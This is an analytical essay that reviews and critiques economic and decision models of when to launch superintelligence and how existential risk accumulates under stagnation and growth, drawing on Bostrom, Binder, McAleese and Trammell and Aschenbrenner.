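There is no record of past halts from which to estimate *g*, but there are reasons to think it depends on the kind of halt. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), a working paper on when to launch AI far more capable than people, describes how a short moratorium could become a permanent ban without anyone deciding on one. People who intend to launch may find a reason to wait each time the date arrives. It could also happen if everyone is consistent. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, they personally gain from waiting a few decades, and by then their successors are in the same position.

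Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent this kind of endless postponement unless one dominant actor or an international body controlled the timing. He considers a halt least likely to become permanent when the leading developer uses up its lead to take extra precautions, because the halt ends once a competitor catches up. A government moratorium is more likely to last too long, especially if it grows out of a political movement that stigmatises the idea of superintelligence. A tightly enforced worldwide ban is most likely to become permanent, because development could not continue anywhere.

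These mechanisms are plausible, but Bostrom attaches no probabilities to them, and the limit is very sensitive to *g*. Supporters of a halt could try to raise *g* by making the halt easy to escape, but if less careful states or secret projects then go on developing the technology, *y* may rise too.

### Bostrom's threshold of 97%

Bostrom's simplest model gives a very high break-even probability. It compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it, and it values the results by the remaining life expectancy of people alive today. He puts this at 40 years without superintelligence, roughly the global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). He assumes that with superintelligence, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. That implies an average of around 1,400 more years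 of life.

If launching has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises average remaining life when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40. This is true for any *x* below about 97%. To allow for the quality of life as well as its length, let *m*₀ and *m*₁ be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ the value of a year of life before and after. At a constant death rate *m*, a person can expect 1/*m* more years, so the general condition is

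*x* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁)/(*q*₁*m*₀)

Bostrom works out the limit for two assumptions about how long people would live after a successful launch.

| Value of a year after success, compared with now | 1,400 years of remaining life | 60 years of remaining life |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 97.1% | 33.3% |
| Twice as high | 98.6% | 66.7% |
| Ten times as high | 99.7% | 93.3% |

The 97% is a special case of the earlier formula, with *y* and *g* both set to zero and *s* equal to 40/1,400, or about 0.03. This case rests on the assumptions that refusal is permanent and that it leaves people with only 3% of what they could have gained. Changing either assumption makes a large difference. Several readers of the paper objected that ordinary medical research might greatly extend life without superintelligence. If people alive today had even a 20% chance of getting their 1,400 years that way, refusing would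 be worth 312 years on average (0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 1,400), and the limit would fall to 78%.

The limit also falls if people care less about years in the far future. Bostrom's medium discount rate is 3% a year. Adding it to both death rates in the formula makes 40 expected years worth about 18.2 years now and 1,400 worth about 32.6, so the limit drops to 44%. His later models, which concern how long to wait, include discounting and also allow for additional years being worth less to someone who already has many.

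Failure may also be better or worse than the model assumes. Bostrom points out that a superintelligence with the wrong goals might not kill everyone, so the acceptable probability of failure could be even higher than 97%. Some readers worried instead that a few powerful people or the AI itself might keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If failure were as bad as 1,400 years of good life are good, the acceptable probability of failure would be about 49%.

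Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist, which philosophers call a person-affecting view, and leaves an analysis that counts future generations for later work. Counting future people does not always lower the high limit, since the 92% limit in the earlier table applies to the whole future of humanity. The restriction to existing people makes a long delay equivalent to a permanent refusal, as in Bostrom's earlier case of a transition that comes eighty years late. For a halt of that length, someone who counts future people might set *g* at 95% and accept a risk of about 6%, while someone who counts only existing people would set *g* near zero and accept a risk of up to 97%.

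In the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader objected that existing people want more than a long and healthy life. For example, they want their children to be happy and don't want the world to end. Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences. He said he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but thought it worth studying as a possible part of a more complex view.

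### The objection about killing 97% of people

Another reader based an objection on a footnote in which Bostrom says that *x* can also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies in the launch. Suppose a launch is certain to kill 97% of people and give the survivors 1,400 years each. The average is 42 years per person (0.03 × 1,400), two more than if nobody launches. By the model's measure, this launch is better than refusing, and exactly as good as one with a 97% chance of killing everyone and a 3% chance of killing no one. But almost everyone would find the launch that is certain to kill 97% of people monstrous.

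The reader then argued that the gamble is worse than the certain killing for anyone who cares even slightly about future generations. Survivors of the certain killing could have children and rebuild, but the gamble would most likely leave nobody alive. So anyone who rejects the certain killing ought to reject the gamble too.

Bostrom replied that he had not meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable, only that, under the model's assumptions, launching raises life expectancy at any risk below that level. The model leaves out other considerations, such as how the years are distributed. He added that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing technological progress to continue, even if both score the same on some measure of outcomes. Choosing the victims at random would give everyone the same chance of surviving beforehand but still leave people with very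 unequal lives, which some egalitarians object to.

The objection shows that life expectancy alone cannot determine what is acceptable. An average is the same whether a few people get nearly all the years or everyone has a small chance of getting them, and most people think this difference matters. The point is conceded in the reply, which is also a fair account of what the model can prove, but Bostrom's own wording suggests the other reading. He titles his list of limits "Acceptable AI-risk", and in his abstract he describes high probabilities of catastrophe as "often worth accepting".

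The further step, from rejecting the killing to rejecting the gamble, is weaker because it works only if the killing is wrong for its results. Ten patients who will soon die of a disease might each reasonably agree to an operation with a 30% chance of killing them, and on average three would die. It would still be wrong for a surgeon to kill three of them to cure the other seven. The expected number of deaths is the same, so the killing must be wrong for another reason, perhaps because it kills some people for the benefit of others, or because they didn't consent.

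The gamble also raises a problem of consent. Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, but a surgical patient accepts the risk for herself, while a launch would impose it on billions of people, many of whom would refuse. When a reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* raised a similar point, Bostrom answered that one can study the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it. He is right, and that is a good reason to calculate the threshold. But even if an operation would lengthen a patient's life on average, her doctor has no right to perform it if she refuses.

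## Choosing how long to wait

A government weighing a dangerous technology can usually wait for researchers to make it safer, rather than accept it today or refuse it forever. Waiting lowers the transition risk, but background risk accumulates in the meantime, so the government has to choose when to accept the technology. The same choice arises for a geoengineering project that could permanently end the threat from climate change, but could cause another catastrophe if engineers rushed it.

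### When waiting stops paying

Bostrom cites a minimalist model of this choice by Binder (2021). Humanity succeeds if it survives until it deploys the technology and then deploys it safely, and nothing else counts. A safe deployment also ends the background risk. If the background hazard rate is *h* and the transition risk at time *t* is *x*, deploying at time *t* succeeds with probability

e^(−*ht*) × (1 − *x*)

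The first factor is the chance of surviving the wait, and the second is the chance that deployment goes safely. Each year of waiting reduces the chance of survival by a proportion of about *h*, so waiting is worthwhile as long as it raises the chance of safe deployment by a larger proportion.

Suppose the background hazard is 1% a year and a year of research cuts the transition risk by a tenth. If the transition risk is now 20%, waiting a year lowers it to 18% and raises the chance of a safe deployment from 80% to 82%. That relative gain of 2.5% exceeds the 1% chance of dying out during the year, so the wait is worthwhile. If the transition risk is only 5%, waiting a year raises the chance of a safe deployment from 95% to 95.5%, a relative gain of about 0.5%. This is less than the 1% hazard, so humanity should deploy.

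If the transition risk falls continuously at a proportional rate *k*, the chance of a safe deployment grows at the rate *kx*/(1 − *x*). Setting this equal to *h* gives the level of risk at which to deploy:

*x* = *h*/(*h* + *k*)

| Rate of safety progress (*k*) | Background hazard per year (*h*) | Deploy when the risk reaches | Wait if the risk starts at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 9.1% | 79 years |
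| 10% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 30 years |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 9 years |
| 1% | 1% | 50% | None |
| 10% | 1% | 9.1% | 8 years |
| 50% | 1% | 2.0% | 5 years |

The starting risk does not appear in the formula. It affects how long humanity has to wait, but not the level of risk it should accept at the end.

If nothing can make the technology safer, *k* is zero and humanity should deploy it at once, even if it has a 99% chance of killing everyone, because a persistent background hazard is certain to kill everyone eventually and a 1% chance of success is better than none. But the model gives no value to the time before extinction. Someone who places great value on another hundred thousand years of ordinary human life has no reason to accept that gamble.

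The rule can also fail when safety progress is uneven, because it compares the gain and the loss at a single moment. Suppose the risk is 20%, the background hazard is 1% a year, and researchers expect no progress for five years, followed by a breakthrough that halves the risk. Following the rule means deploying now, with an 80% chance of success. Waiting for the breakthrough gives about 86% (0.951 × 0.90). Finding the better option in such cases requires comparing the overall chance of success for each possible deployment date.

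### Actors who count only their own survival

A nuclear war could destroy a country without ending humanity, so a government that cares only about its own country's survival faces a higher background hazard than humanity does. Suppose safety work cuts the transition risk by 10% a year, and the background hazard is 0.1% a year for humanity but 1% a year for the government. Humanity should then wait until the transition risk falls to about 1%, but the government will deploy when it is still about 9%, even though an accident would kill everyone.

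This difference can make sharing a safety method dangerous, though only under certain conditions. Suppose the transition risk is 12%. The government would wait nearly three years, until the risk fell to 9%. If someone publishes a method that cuts the risk to 8%, the government deploys immediately. So far the method has helped, since the government would otherwise have deployed at 9%.

The method does harm only if something better might have happened during those three years. Suppose a treaty might have put the technology under an international body that would wait about 25 years, until the risk was 1%. The total risk, including background risk, would then be about 3.4%. Publishing the method raises the total risk if the treaty had more than about a 23% chance of coming in time. If a developer is going to deploy whatever the risk, sharing the method with it can only help.

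### McAleese's comparison

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) was an early attempt to quantify this trade-off for superintelligence. McAleese guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. He also assumed that each year of alignment research (work on making AI pursue the goals people intend) would lower that chance by one percentage point, so the problem would take about 50 years to solve.

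To estimate the risk that delay adds, McAleese used Ord's estimates of the risk this century from natural hazards, nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage. Together they come to about 0.3% a century, or 0.003% a year, so a year's delay would remove about 300 times as much risk as it added. McAleese concluded that if these were the only other dangers, humanity could wait a thousand years for superintelligence without accumulating much background risk.

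New technologies other than AI make the comparison closer. Ord put the risk this century at 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 for unforeseen human-made dangers and 1 in 50 for other human-made ones. McAleese combined these into a risk of about 8%, not far below Ord's 10% for AI. He argued that if this risk is higher than the risk from AI, or is growing, building superintelligence sooner might lower the total risk, since a safe superintelligence could protect humanity from the other technologies.

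But the timing depends on how much a year's delay changes each risk, which the century totals don't show. Spread evenly, 8% a century is only about 0.08% a year, less than a tenth of the one percentage point by which McAleese assumes the risk from superintelligence falls each year. The danger could instead arrive all at once with a new technology. Suppose all 8% comes in year ten. Deploying superintelligence in year nine, when its own risk would be 41%, gives a 59% chance of success. Waiting until year 49 means facing the other danger first, but the risk from superintelligence would then be 1%, so the chance of success is about 91% (0.92 × 0.99). On McAleese's assumptions, a delay of decades is still right, though he thought a delay of hundreds of years would probably be unwise.

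The conclusion depends on the assumed progress of one percentage point a year, which is a guess. McAleese defended it by arguing that existential risks differ by orders of magnitude, so an estimate within a factor of ten is good enough to compare them. That is only just true here. When the risk from AI is 50%, background risk matters only in the half of futures where deployment would go safely. Waiting therefore reduces total risk if progress exceeds half the annual background risk of 0.09%, or 0.045 points a year. Progress ten times slower than McAleese assumed would still justify waiting, but progress 25 times slower would not.

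The best time to deploy also depends on whether progress slows. If the risk falls steadily by one percentage point a year, humanity could deploy after about 50 years with a chance of success near 95%. If researchers solve the easy problems first, the risk might instead fall by 2% of its remaining level each year, which is also one point in the first year but less in each later year. By Binder's rule, humanity should then deploy when the risk reaches about 4%, after roughly 120 years, with an 86% chance of success overall.

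A delay could even make AI more dangerous. McAleese worried that if computer chips kept getting cheaper, more groups could afford to build a superintelligence, including groups too poor to employ safety researchers. A war could also end the cooperation that safety depends on. If the risk from AI rises or stays the same during a delay, this model no longer supports waiting, however low the background risk is.

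McAleese guessed the rate of safety progress, and Bostrom's 2026 paper also assumes rates instead of measuring them. It calculates results for rates from zero to 99% a year, and its more detailed scenarios assume 5% or 10% a year until the technology exists. McAleese's one point out of 50 is a fall of 2%, so those scenarios assume progress two and a half to five times as fast.

### Counting the people who die while waiting

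Bostrom's timing models, like his comparison of launching now with never launching, count only people who are already alive, so the cost of waiting includes every death from old age and disease. The yearly death rates are the same as before: *m*₀ is 1/40, or 2.5%, until the launch, and *m*₁ is 1/1,400 after a successful one. If the risk of catastrophe falls at a continuous rate *r*, expected remaining life is greatest if the launch takes place when that risk reaches

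(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*)

This is close to Binder's formula, with the ordinary death rate in place of the background hazard. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the launch should take place when the risk reaches about 19%. Someone who cared only about humanity's survival and put the background hazard at 0.1% a year would wait until the risk was about 1%.

The table gives Bostrom's best waiting times for a range of starting risks.

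| Yearly fall in risk | Starts at 5% | Starts at 20% | Starts at 50% | Starts at 80% | Starts at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No wait | No wait | No wait | No wait | No wait |
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

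(Bostrom's own table has 14.3 years where this one has 31.4. A reader who recalculated it found the error, and Bostrom's formula confirms the correction.)

The best wait is short when safety progress is very slow or very fast, and longest when it is in between. If the risk barely falls, waiting a year isn't worthwhile, because 2.5% of the people alive would die in that time. If the risk falls very quickly, it soon reaches an acceptable level. In the last column, the best wait rises from nothing to 31 years as progress improves from zero to 1% a year, then drops to two years when progress is 90%.

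How long to wait depends partly on how people value their years. When the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, discounting future years at 3% lengthens the wait from 9.4 years to 11.3. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good as life now, the wait drops to 6.7 years. Bostrom then assumes that extra years matter less to people who already have many, which raises the wait to 8.4 years.

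A better future shortens the wait only up to a point. With 3% discounting and risk falling by 10% a year, even an infinitely good life after the launch would not justify launching immediately at a risk above 34%. When life after the launch is that good, the years before it hardly matter, and people should maximise their chance of living to see a successful launch. This limit on risk equals Binder's *h*/(*h* + *k*), where *h* is the death rate plus the discount rate.

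Bostrom also notes that the old and the sick have reason to want an earlier launch than the young and healthy, because they expect to live fewer years. By his basic formula, if the risk falls by 10% a year, someone who expects to live another 10 years should want a launch once the risk has fallen to 48%, while someone who expects another 60 should want to wait until it is 13%.

Even a modest concern for future generations makes the wait much longer. The reader who found the error in the table also calculated how long people would wait if they were willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future people. When the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the wait grows from 8 months to 11 years. Their life expectancy would still be about 1,000 years, and the risk at launch would fall from nearly 19% to about 6%. Bostrom's short waits therefore depend heavily on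 counting only people who already exist.

### Pausing once the technology exists

Safety research may speed up once researchers have the dangerous system to work with. Bostrom expects only moderate progress before then, because they don't yet know how the system will work. Once it exists, they can study it under controlled conditions, look for ways it might fail, and use its abilities to help them. He calls the resulting burst of progress a "safety windfall" and expects it to fade as they run out of easier problems.

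To model this, he assumes the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after the capability arrives, then 25% a year for one year, then 5% or 10% a year for five years, and 2% a year after that. At these rates, the first 1.3 years remove almost half of the remaining risk. At the 5% rate, the next five years remove only 23% of what is left.

The table shows how long to pause after the capability arrives if progress is 5% a year before it arrives and during the five-year phase. The columns give the risk if the launch took place today.

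| Years until the capability arrives | 5% risk today | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 5 | 3.6 months | 9.4 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years |
| 10 | 1.2 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 20 | No pause | 3.6 months | 11.1 months | 1.3 years |

Many of these pauses last exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years because Bostrom assumed that progress would slow at those points, which makes further waiting less attractive. The lengths therefore depend largely on the phases he chose. The more reliable result is that people should keep pausing while research on the finished system is going quickly.

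Bostrom also concludes from the windfall that it can be worth reaching the capability sooner in order to pause there, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose the risk today is 20% and the capability is five years away. If developers could reach it immediately, the best plan would be to do so, pause for 1.3 years and then launch. That launch would still come 3.7 years before the capability would otherwise have arrived.

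This advice is riskier than a plan that merely includes a pause. It gives up time that would certainly have been available for safety research, in return for a windfall that might be small and a pause that might not happen. Bostrom notes that the leading AI developers are only months ahead of their rivals, so a developer that hurried to the capability could have no time to pause. Someone who doubts that the pause will happen should not follow this advice.

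### Letting test results decide the date

These calculations assume that people know how dangerous the technology is. In practice they would have to find out, so a fixed date is a poor plan because it stays the same whether the evidence is reassuring or alarming. They can instead set a policy for what to do after each possible result.

Bostrom models this by assuming the true risk, when the capability arrives, is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Safety work then lowers the risk through the same phases as before. Each time the risk has fallen by another fifth, researchers run a test that the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk, so a system with an 80% risk fails four times out of five.

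The average of the seven values is 50%. If researchers ran a test straight away, a pass would lower their estimate of the risk to about 20% and a failure would raise it to about 80%. Several passes would give them reason to launch fairly soon, and several failures would give them reason to keep working.

Bostrom's calculations show that tests can lengthen or shorten the average wait. In one scenario, where the capability already exists and progress in the five-year phase is 5% a year, the best fixed pause is 3.9 years. With tests, the wait averages 1.4 years if the system's true initial risk was 1% and 8.9 years if it was 99%. The overall average is about five years, and the average risk at launch falls from 22.9% to 20.6%.

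If progress in the five-year phase is 10% instead, tests shorten the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raise the average risk at launch from 15.4% to 16.9%. Testing is still worthwhile because it spares people years of waiting for a system that was already fairly safe. Across Bostrom's eight scenarios, tests raise expected value by between 0.06% and 3.6%. He attributes these small gains partly to his assumption that the tests are infrequent and not very sensitive.

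The model also overstates how much repeated tests show, because it treats each result as independent evidence. Under that assumption, a dangerous system is very unlikely to pass many times in a row. But if a system had a flaw that none of the tests could detect, it would pass all of them, and the later passes would add no reassurance. The policy also fails, as Bostrom points out, if the people in charge will launch regardless of the results.

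### Waiting to learn when a choice is irreversible

Information can justify waiting even if the technology never gets safer. Suppose a technology has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that would kill everyone, and a year of study would show whether it does. Researchers could not repair the flaw, so if they found it, humanity would have to settle for permanent stagnation, which is worth a tenth as much as success. The background hazard is 0.1% a year.

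Deploying now has an expected value of 0.9. Waiting a year raises it to about 0.909, or 0.999 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1), because humanity can then refuse the technology if the study finds the flaw. Without the study, waiting would be worse than deploying now, at 0.899. Binder's rule would favour immediate deployment even with the study, because the risk isn't falling.

Learning has this value because deployment is irreversible, so people can change their minds only while they wait. If they could notice the flaw and withdraw the technology before it did any harm, they would have no need to wait. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made this argument in 1974 about developing wild land. More recently, Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman used similar reasoning to study how quickly an economy should adopt a powerful new technology.

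The argument weakens if waiting is also hard to reverse. In the example, if the year's delay had more than about a 1.1% chance of becoming a permanent ban, deploying now would be better, because a ban would leave humanity stagnating even if the technology were harmless. This threshold is low because the study has a 90% chance of finding nothing wrong, in which case a permanent ban would sacrifice a great deal for no reason. If the chance of a flaw were 50%, the delay would be worthwhile as long as its chance of becoming permanent was below 11%.

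### Would the launch date ever arrive?

A reader of Bostrom's paper raised a more basic objection to timing models that count only the people now alive. Suppose the model gives a best delay of three years. A year later, those alive still have 40 years left on average, because babies have been born and some old people have died. The reader argued that rerunning the model would then give three years again, and that this would happen every year, so the launch would never take place.

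The objection fails if the risk has fallen as expected. Under Bostrom's formula, the launch should take place when the risk falls to a certain level, which stays the same as long as life expectancy and the rate of safety progress do. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, that level is 19% and the wait is 9.4 years. A year later the risk is 45% and the same calculation gives 8.4 years, so the launch date is the same even though some of the people are different.

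The same reasoning weakens Bostrom's worry that a succession of young, healthy leaders might put off the launch indefinitely. Leaders who always had 60 years left to live would wait until the risk fell to 13% instead of 19%, but each group would inherit a safer technology than the last, so the risk would eventually reach 13% and the leaders at that time would launch.

People could still postpone the launch forever if safety research keeps falling short of forecasts. If they expect the risk to fall by 10% a year but it stays at 50%, they will get a wait of 9.4 years each time they redo the calculation. They could correct their forecast by basing it on the progress researchers have actually made. By the basic formula, if a 50% risk was never going to fall, they should have launched at the start.

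Longer lives could also keep pushing back the launch date. As ordinary medicine improves, people lose less by waiting, so the acceptable level of risk drops. In Bostrom's model with phases, if the capability has just arrived, the risk is 50% and progress in the five-year phase is 5% a year, the best pause is 1.3 years. It would grow to 6.3 years if the ordinary death rate fell at once to the level he expects after a successful launch. The pause stays finite because he also assumes that life after the launch would be twice as good. Without that improvement, people who already expected to live for 1,400 years would gain nothing from a launch, and it would be right to postpone it forever.

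## Estimating how risk accumulates under stagnation and under growth

Binder's deployment rule takes the background hazard as an input and assumes it is constant. That is a fair description of stagnation, in which people keep the same weapons, laboratories and defences. At a hazard of 0.1% a year, humanity's chance of survival falls to one half after about 693 years. In relative terms, a ten-year halt reduces that chance by about 1%, and a century-long halt reduces it by about 9.5%. Growth changes the hazard, but researchers disagree about whether it raises or lowers it.

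The 0.1% figure is a convention rather than a measurement, and economists who model existential risk often borrow it from Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate change. The risk from natural hazards is far smaller. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues estimated in 2019 that the natural extinction rate is below one in 870,000 a year. At that rate, humanity's chance of survival would fall to one half after about 600,000 years.

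### When humanity can survive indefinitely

Let *X* be cumulative risk, the sum of the hazard over all future time. The chance of surviving forever is e^(−*X*), which is above zero only if *X* is finite. The hazard therefore has to fall fast enough to keep *X* finite.

Suppose the annual risk of existential catastrophe starts at 0.1% and falls by 1% of its level each year. The annual risks then add up to 0.1 over all time, and humanity has about a 90% chance of surviving indefinitely. Now suppose the annual risk falls more and more slowly, to half its starting level after one century, a third after two and a quarter after three. The sum then grows without limit, so catastrophe is eventually certain, but the chance of survival takes about 100,000 years to fall to one half. A proof of eventual catastrophe may therefore not matter much to someone thinking about the next few millennia.

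### Less time at each dangerous level

Trammell and Aschenbrenner start with a model in which the hazard depends only on the level of technology, *A*. Each level has its own hazard, *h*(*A*), and humanity runs it for as long as it stays at that level. Cumulative risk is therefore the sum, over all levels, of the hazard divided by the speed of progress:

*X* = ∫ *h*(*A*) ÷ (speed at *A*) d*A*

Suppose humanity must pass through a dangerous stage of technological development that takes a century at the normal pace and carries a 0.1% risk of existential catastrophe each year, after which it is safe. Its chance of surviving to the safe stage is about 90%. If development goes twice as fast and the annual risk stays the same, the dangerous stage lasts 50 years and the chance rises to about 95%. If development stops permanently halfway through, the chance is zero because humanity remains in the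 dangerous stage.

The result holds even while the hazard is rising. Faster progress then brings the more dangerous years sooner, so people living through them may think it has made humanity less safe, even though it has shortened the dangerous period as a whole. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly hazard might be much lower than today's, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again, and humanity would presumably not survive if this happened enough times.

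If the hazard never falls towards zero, catastrophe is certain at any speed of progress, so faster progress can't make it more probable. But faster progress can still bring the catastrophe sooner, which is a loss to anyone who values the time before it.

This model gives no reason to expect that more advanced technology will be safer. It also applies only if everything that affects the hazard speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that promoting vaccines while discouraging the engineering of pathogens may well do more good than speeding up or slowing down research in general.

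### Why a richer society might become safer

The first version of the paper by Trammell and Aschenbrenner, which Aschenbrenner wrote alone in 2019, offers an economic reason to expect safety. Workers and scientists produce either consumption goods or safety goods, which include pollution control, laboratory protection and arms treaties. If *C* is total consumption, *H* is total safety output and *b* is a constant, the yearly hazard is

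*h* = *b* × *C*^*ε* ÷ *H*^*β*

The exponents *ε* and *β* measure how strongly consumption raises the hazard and how strongly safety lowers it. In Aschenbrenner's illustration they are 0.4 and 0.3, so doubling both kinds of output raises the hazard by about 7%. With these values, a society that devoted a constant share of its effort to safety would face an ever-growing hazard. He thinks *ε* is probably larger than *β*, because the share spent on safety seems to have risen from almost nothing over the last century or two, and the risk has risen anyway.

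But a society that allocates its effort well won't keep that share fixed. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their welfare and staying alive becomes more valuable, so they move workers, and later scientists, into safety. If *ε* is larger than *β*, humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely provided that *η*, the measure of risk aversion in Martin and Pindyck's rule, is above 1 and (*ε* − *β*)/*β* is less than the productivity of research. The model measures this productivity as the long-run growth in output per person for each 1% of population growth, and estimates of it run from 0.5 to 2.

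In the illustration, (*ε* − *β*)/*β* is 0.33, which is low enough for survival to be possible. Raising *ε* to 0.5 doubles it to 0.67. If research productivity is only 0.5, catastrophe is then certain whatever society does. Stopping growth doesn't help, because the hazard stays at its present level and catastrophe eventually happens anyway. Aschenbrenner calls this case "surprisingly possible" but sets it aside because no action could then change humanity's long-run prospects.

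A small change in a number that nobody has measured therefore determines whether the model predicts a hopeful future or a hopeless one. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, a critique of the 2019 paper, objects to the hazard equation for this reason. It grants that the equation might turn out to be roughly right, but argues that there is little evidence for it and that humanity's prospects in the model depend on the two exponents even if people coordinate perfectly and care about the future as much as the present.

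The version that Trammell and Aschenbrenner wrote together in 2024 is simpler. Technology *A* sets the most that people could consume, and they choose what share *c* of it to consume. They give up the rest for safety, either by spending on it or by banning risky products. The hazard is

*h* = *b* × *A*^*α* × *c*^*β*

Here *α* is positive, so technology makes the world more dangerous unless people respond. But *β* is larger than *α*, so they could lower the hazard by keeping their consumption fixed and devoting all new capacity to safety.

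While people are poor, they value consumption more than the safety they could gain by giving some of it up, so they consume everything and the hazard rises with technology. As they get richer, they start to sacrifice some consumption for safety, and the hazard falls. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve, a term they also use for pollution that rises as a country industrialises and falls once it is rich.

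Whether the hazard falls fast enough depends on *η*. If people choose well, the welfare they would gain by consuming 1% more equals the harm from the extra risk, which is proportional to the hazard times the value of civilisation's future. When *η* is above 1, as in most estimates, that gain shrinks towards zero as people get richer while the value of the future approaches a ceiling, so the hazard must also shrink towards zero. When *η* is below 1, the gain and the value of the future grow at the same rate, so the hazard settles at a constant level and catastrophe is eventually certain.

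In their simulation, technology grows by 2% a year, *η* is 1.5, *α* is 1 and *β* is 2. The hazard is 0.1% today, rises for about 25 more years and then declines, and humanity has a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely. This outcome requires people to give up a growing share of what they could consume. By the model's formulas, the share they still consume falls by at least 1.2% a year once the hazard starts to decline. Two centuries later, they would be giving up more than nine tenths, though they would still be getting richer.

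At the same parameter values, if technology grew in proportion to a power of time instead of exponentially, that power would have to be greater than 5 for there to be any chance of avoiding catastrophe. Linear growth would leave catastrophe certain.

### Where the result fails

The prediction that risk will fall depends on policy responding to risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which policy doesn't respond. Safety measures improve over time regardless of how fast technology advances, and they cut the hazard in proportion to 1/(1 + *t*)², while technology raises it in proportion to (1 + *t*)^*k*. If *k* is 0.5, cumulative risk is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14%. If faster progress raises *k* to 1.5, cumulative risk is infinite and the chance of survival is zero.

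Competition is one reason to expect poor policy. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms competing to build artificial general intelligence, or AI with broadly human abilities. Once the market exceeds a critical size, the firms race even though each expects to end up worse off. A richer world offers a larger market, so growth could strengthen the incentive to race as well as the willingness to pay for safety. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds that an AI system's values might become fixed before people realise that growth is raising the risk, in which case the safety spending might never come.

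A commenter in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth* raised a different problem, which is that stagnation might be better if the present hazard is low and growth leads through a period of very high risk. Suppose stagnation would keep the hazard at today's 0.01% a year, while growth would bring a peak with a 50% chance of human extinction, followed by safety. After the peak, stagnation gives humanity a better chance of surviving to any date within roughly the first 6,900 years, and a worse chance of surviving to any later date. Which option is better depends on how much of the value at stake lies beyond that point.

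These models also make permanent stagnation look much worse than a pause. In the 2024 simulation, leaping ten years ahead would raise the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points, and stopping for ten years before resuming would lower it by about the same amount. If safety research during the pause cut the one-off risk from a new technology from 10% to 9%, that would make up for the lost chance of survival. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary on the latest version of the paper, misses this distinction when it treats the danger of stagnation as an argument against pausing. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their result is no argument against regulating risky technologies, since one of the main ways growth lowers risk in their model is by bringing strict regulation sooner.

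### When the danger lies in the change itself

Hurrying through the dangerous levels may not reduce transition risk. Suppose humanity is going to run ten experiments, each with a 1% chance of killing everyone. It has about a 90% chance of surviving all ten, whether they take ten years or a thousand. If there were no background risk, never running them would be safer.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard also depend on the speed of progress, raised to a power *ζ*. If policy does not respond, the total transition risk over a given range of technology is proportional to speed^(*ζ* − 1). When *ζ* is 1, as in the economist Charles Jones's model of the trade-off between consumption and extinction risk, speed does not change this total. When *ζ* is above 1, faster progress makes each step more dangerous.

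The table combines the two kinds of risk, using invented figures. Advancing through a given stretch of technological development takes a century at normal speed and adds a cumulative transition risk of 0.1. The background hazard is 0.1% a year.

| Speed | Years needed | Survival if haste is harmless (*ζ* = 1) | Survival if transition risk grows with speed (*ζ* = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 200 | 74% | 78% |
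| Normal | 100 | 82% | 82% |
| Double | 50 | 86% | 78% |
| Four times | 25 | 88% | 65% |

In the third column, faster is always better because speed reduces background risk and doesn't change transition risk. In the last column, normal speed is best. In the newest version of their paper, from December 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. In a passage that 2PM quotes, they add that this rate can be finite when going faster makes progress more dangerous, but stays positive as long as there is any background risk.

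Policy can change the effect of acceleration on risk, because greater danger at any one time motivates more spending on safety. Once people are making sacrifices for safety, a brief acceleration in the 2024 model lowers risk as long as *ζ* is below 1 + *β*/(*η* − 1), which is 5 if *β* is 2 and *η* is 1.5. This threshold is probably too high, because it assumes that one safety measure can protect against many experiments at once, as testing wastewater for new pathogens does. Equipment that every laboratory has to buy for itself gives no such saving, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their formula exaggerates the effect.

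### Whether progress brings the end forward

Besides affecting survival, faster progress lets people enjoy better lives sooner. Ord examines this benefit in Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024). He imagines a burst of progress that puts science, technology, the economy and moral norms one year ahead of where they would have been, and asks what humanity gains over its whole history.

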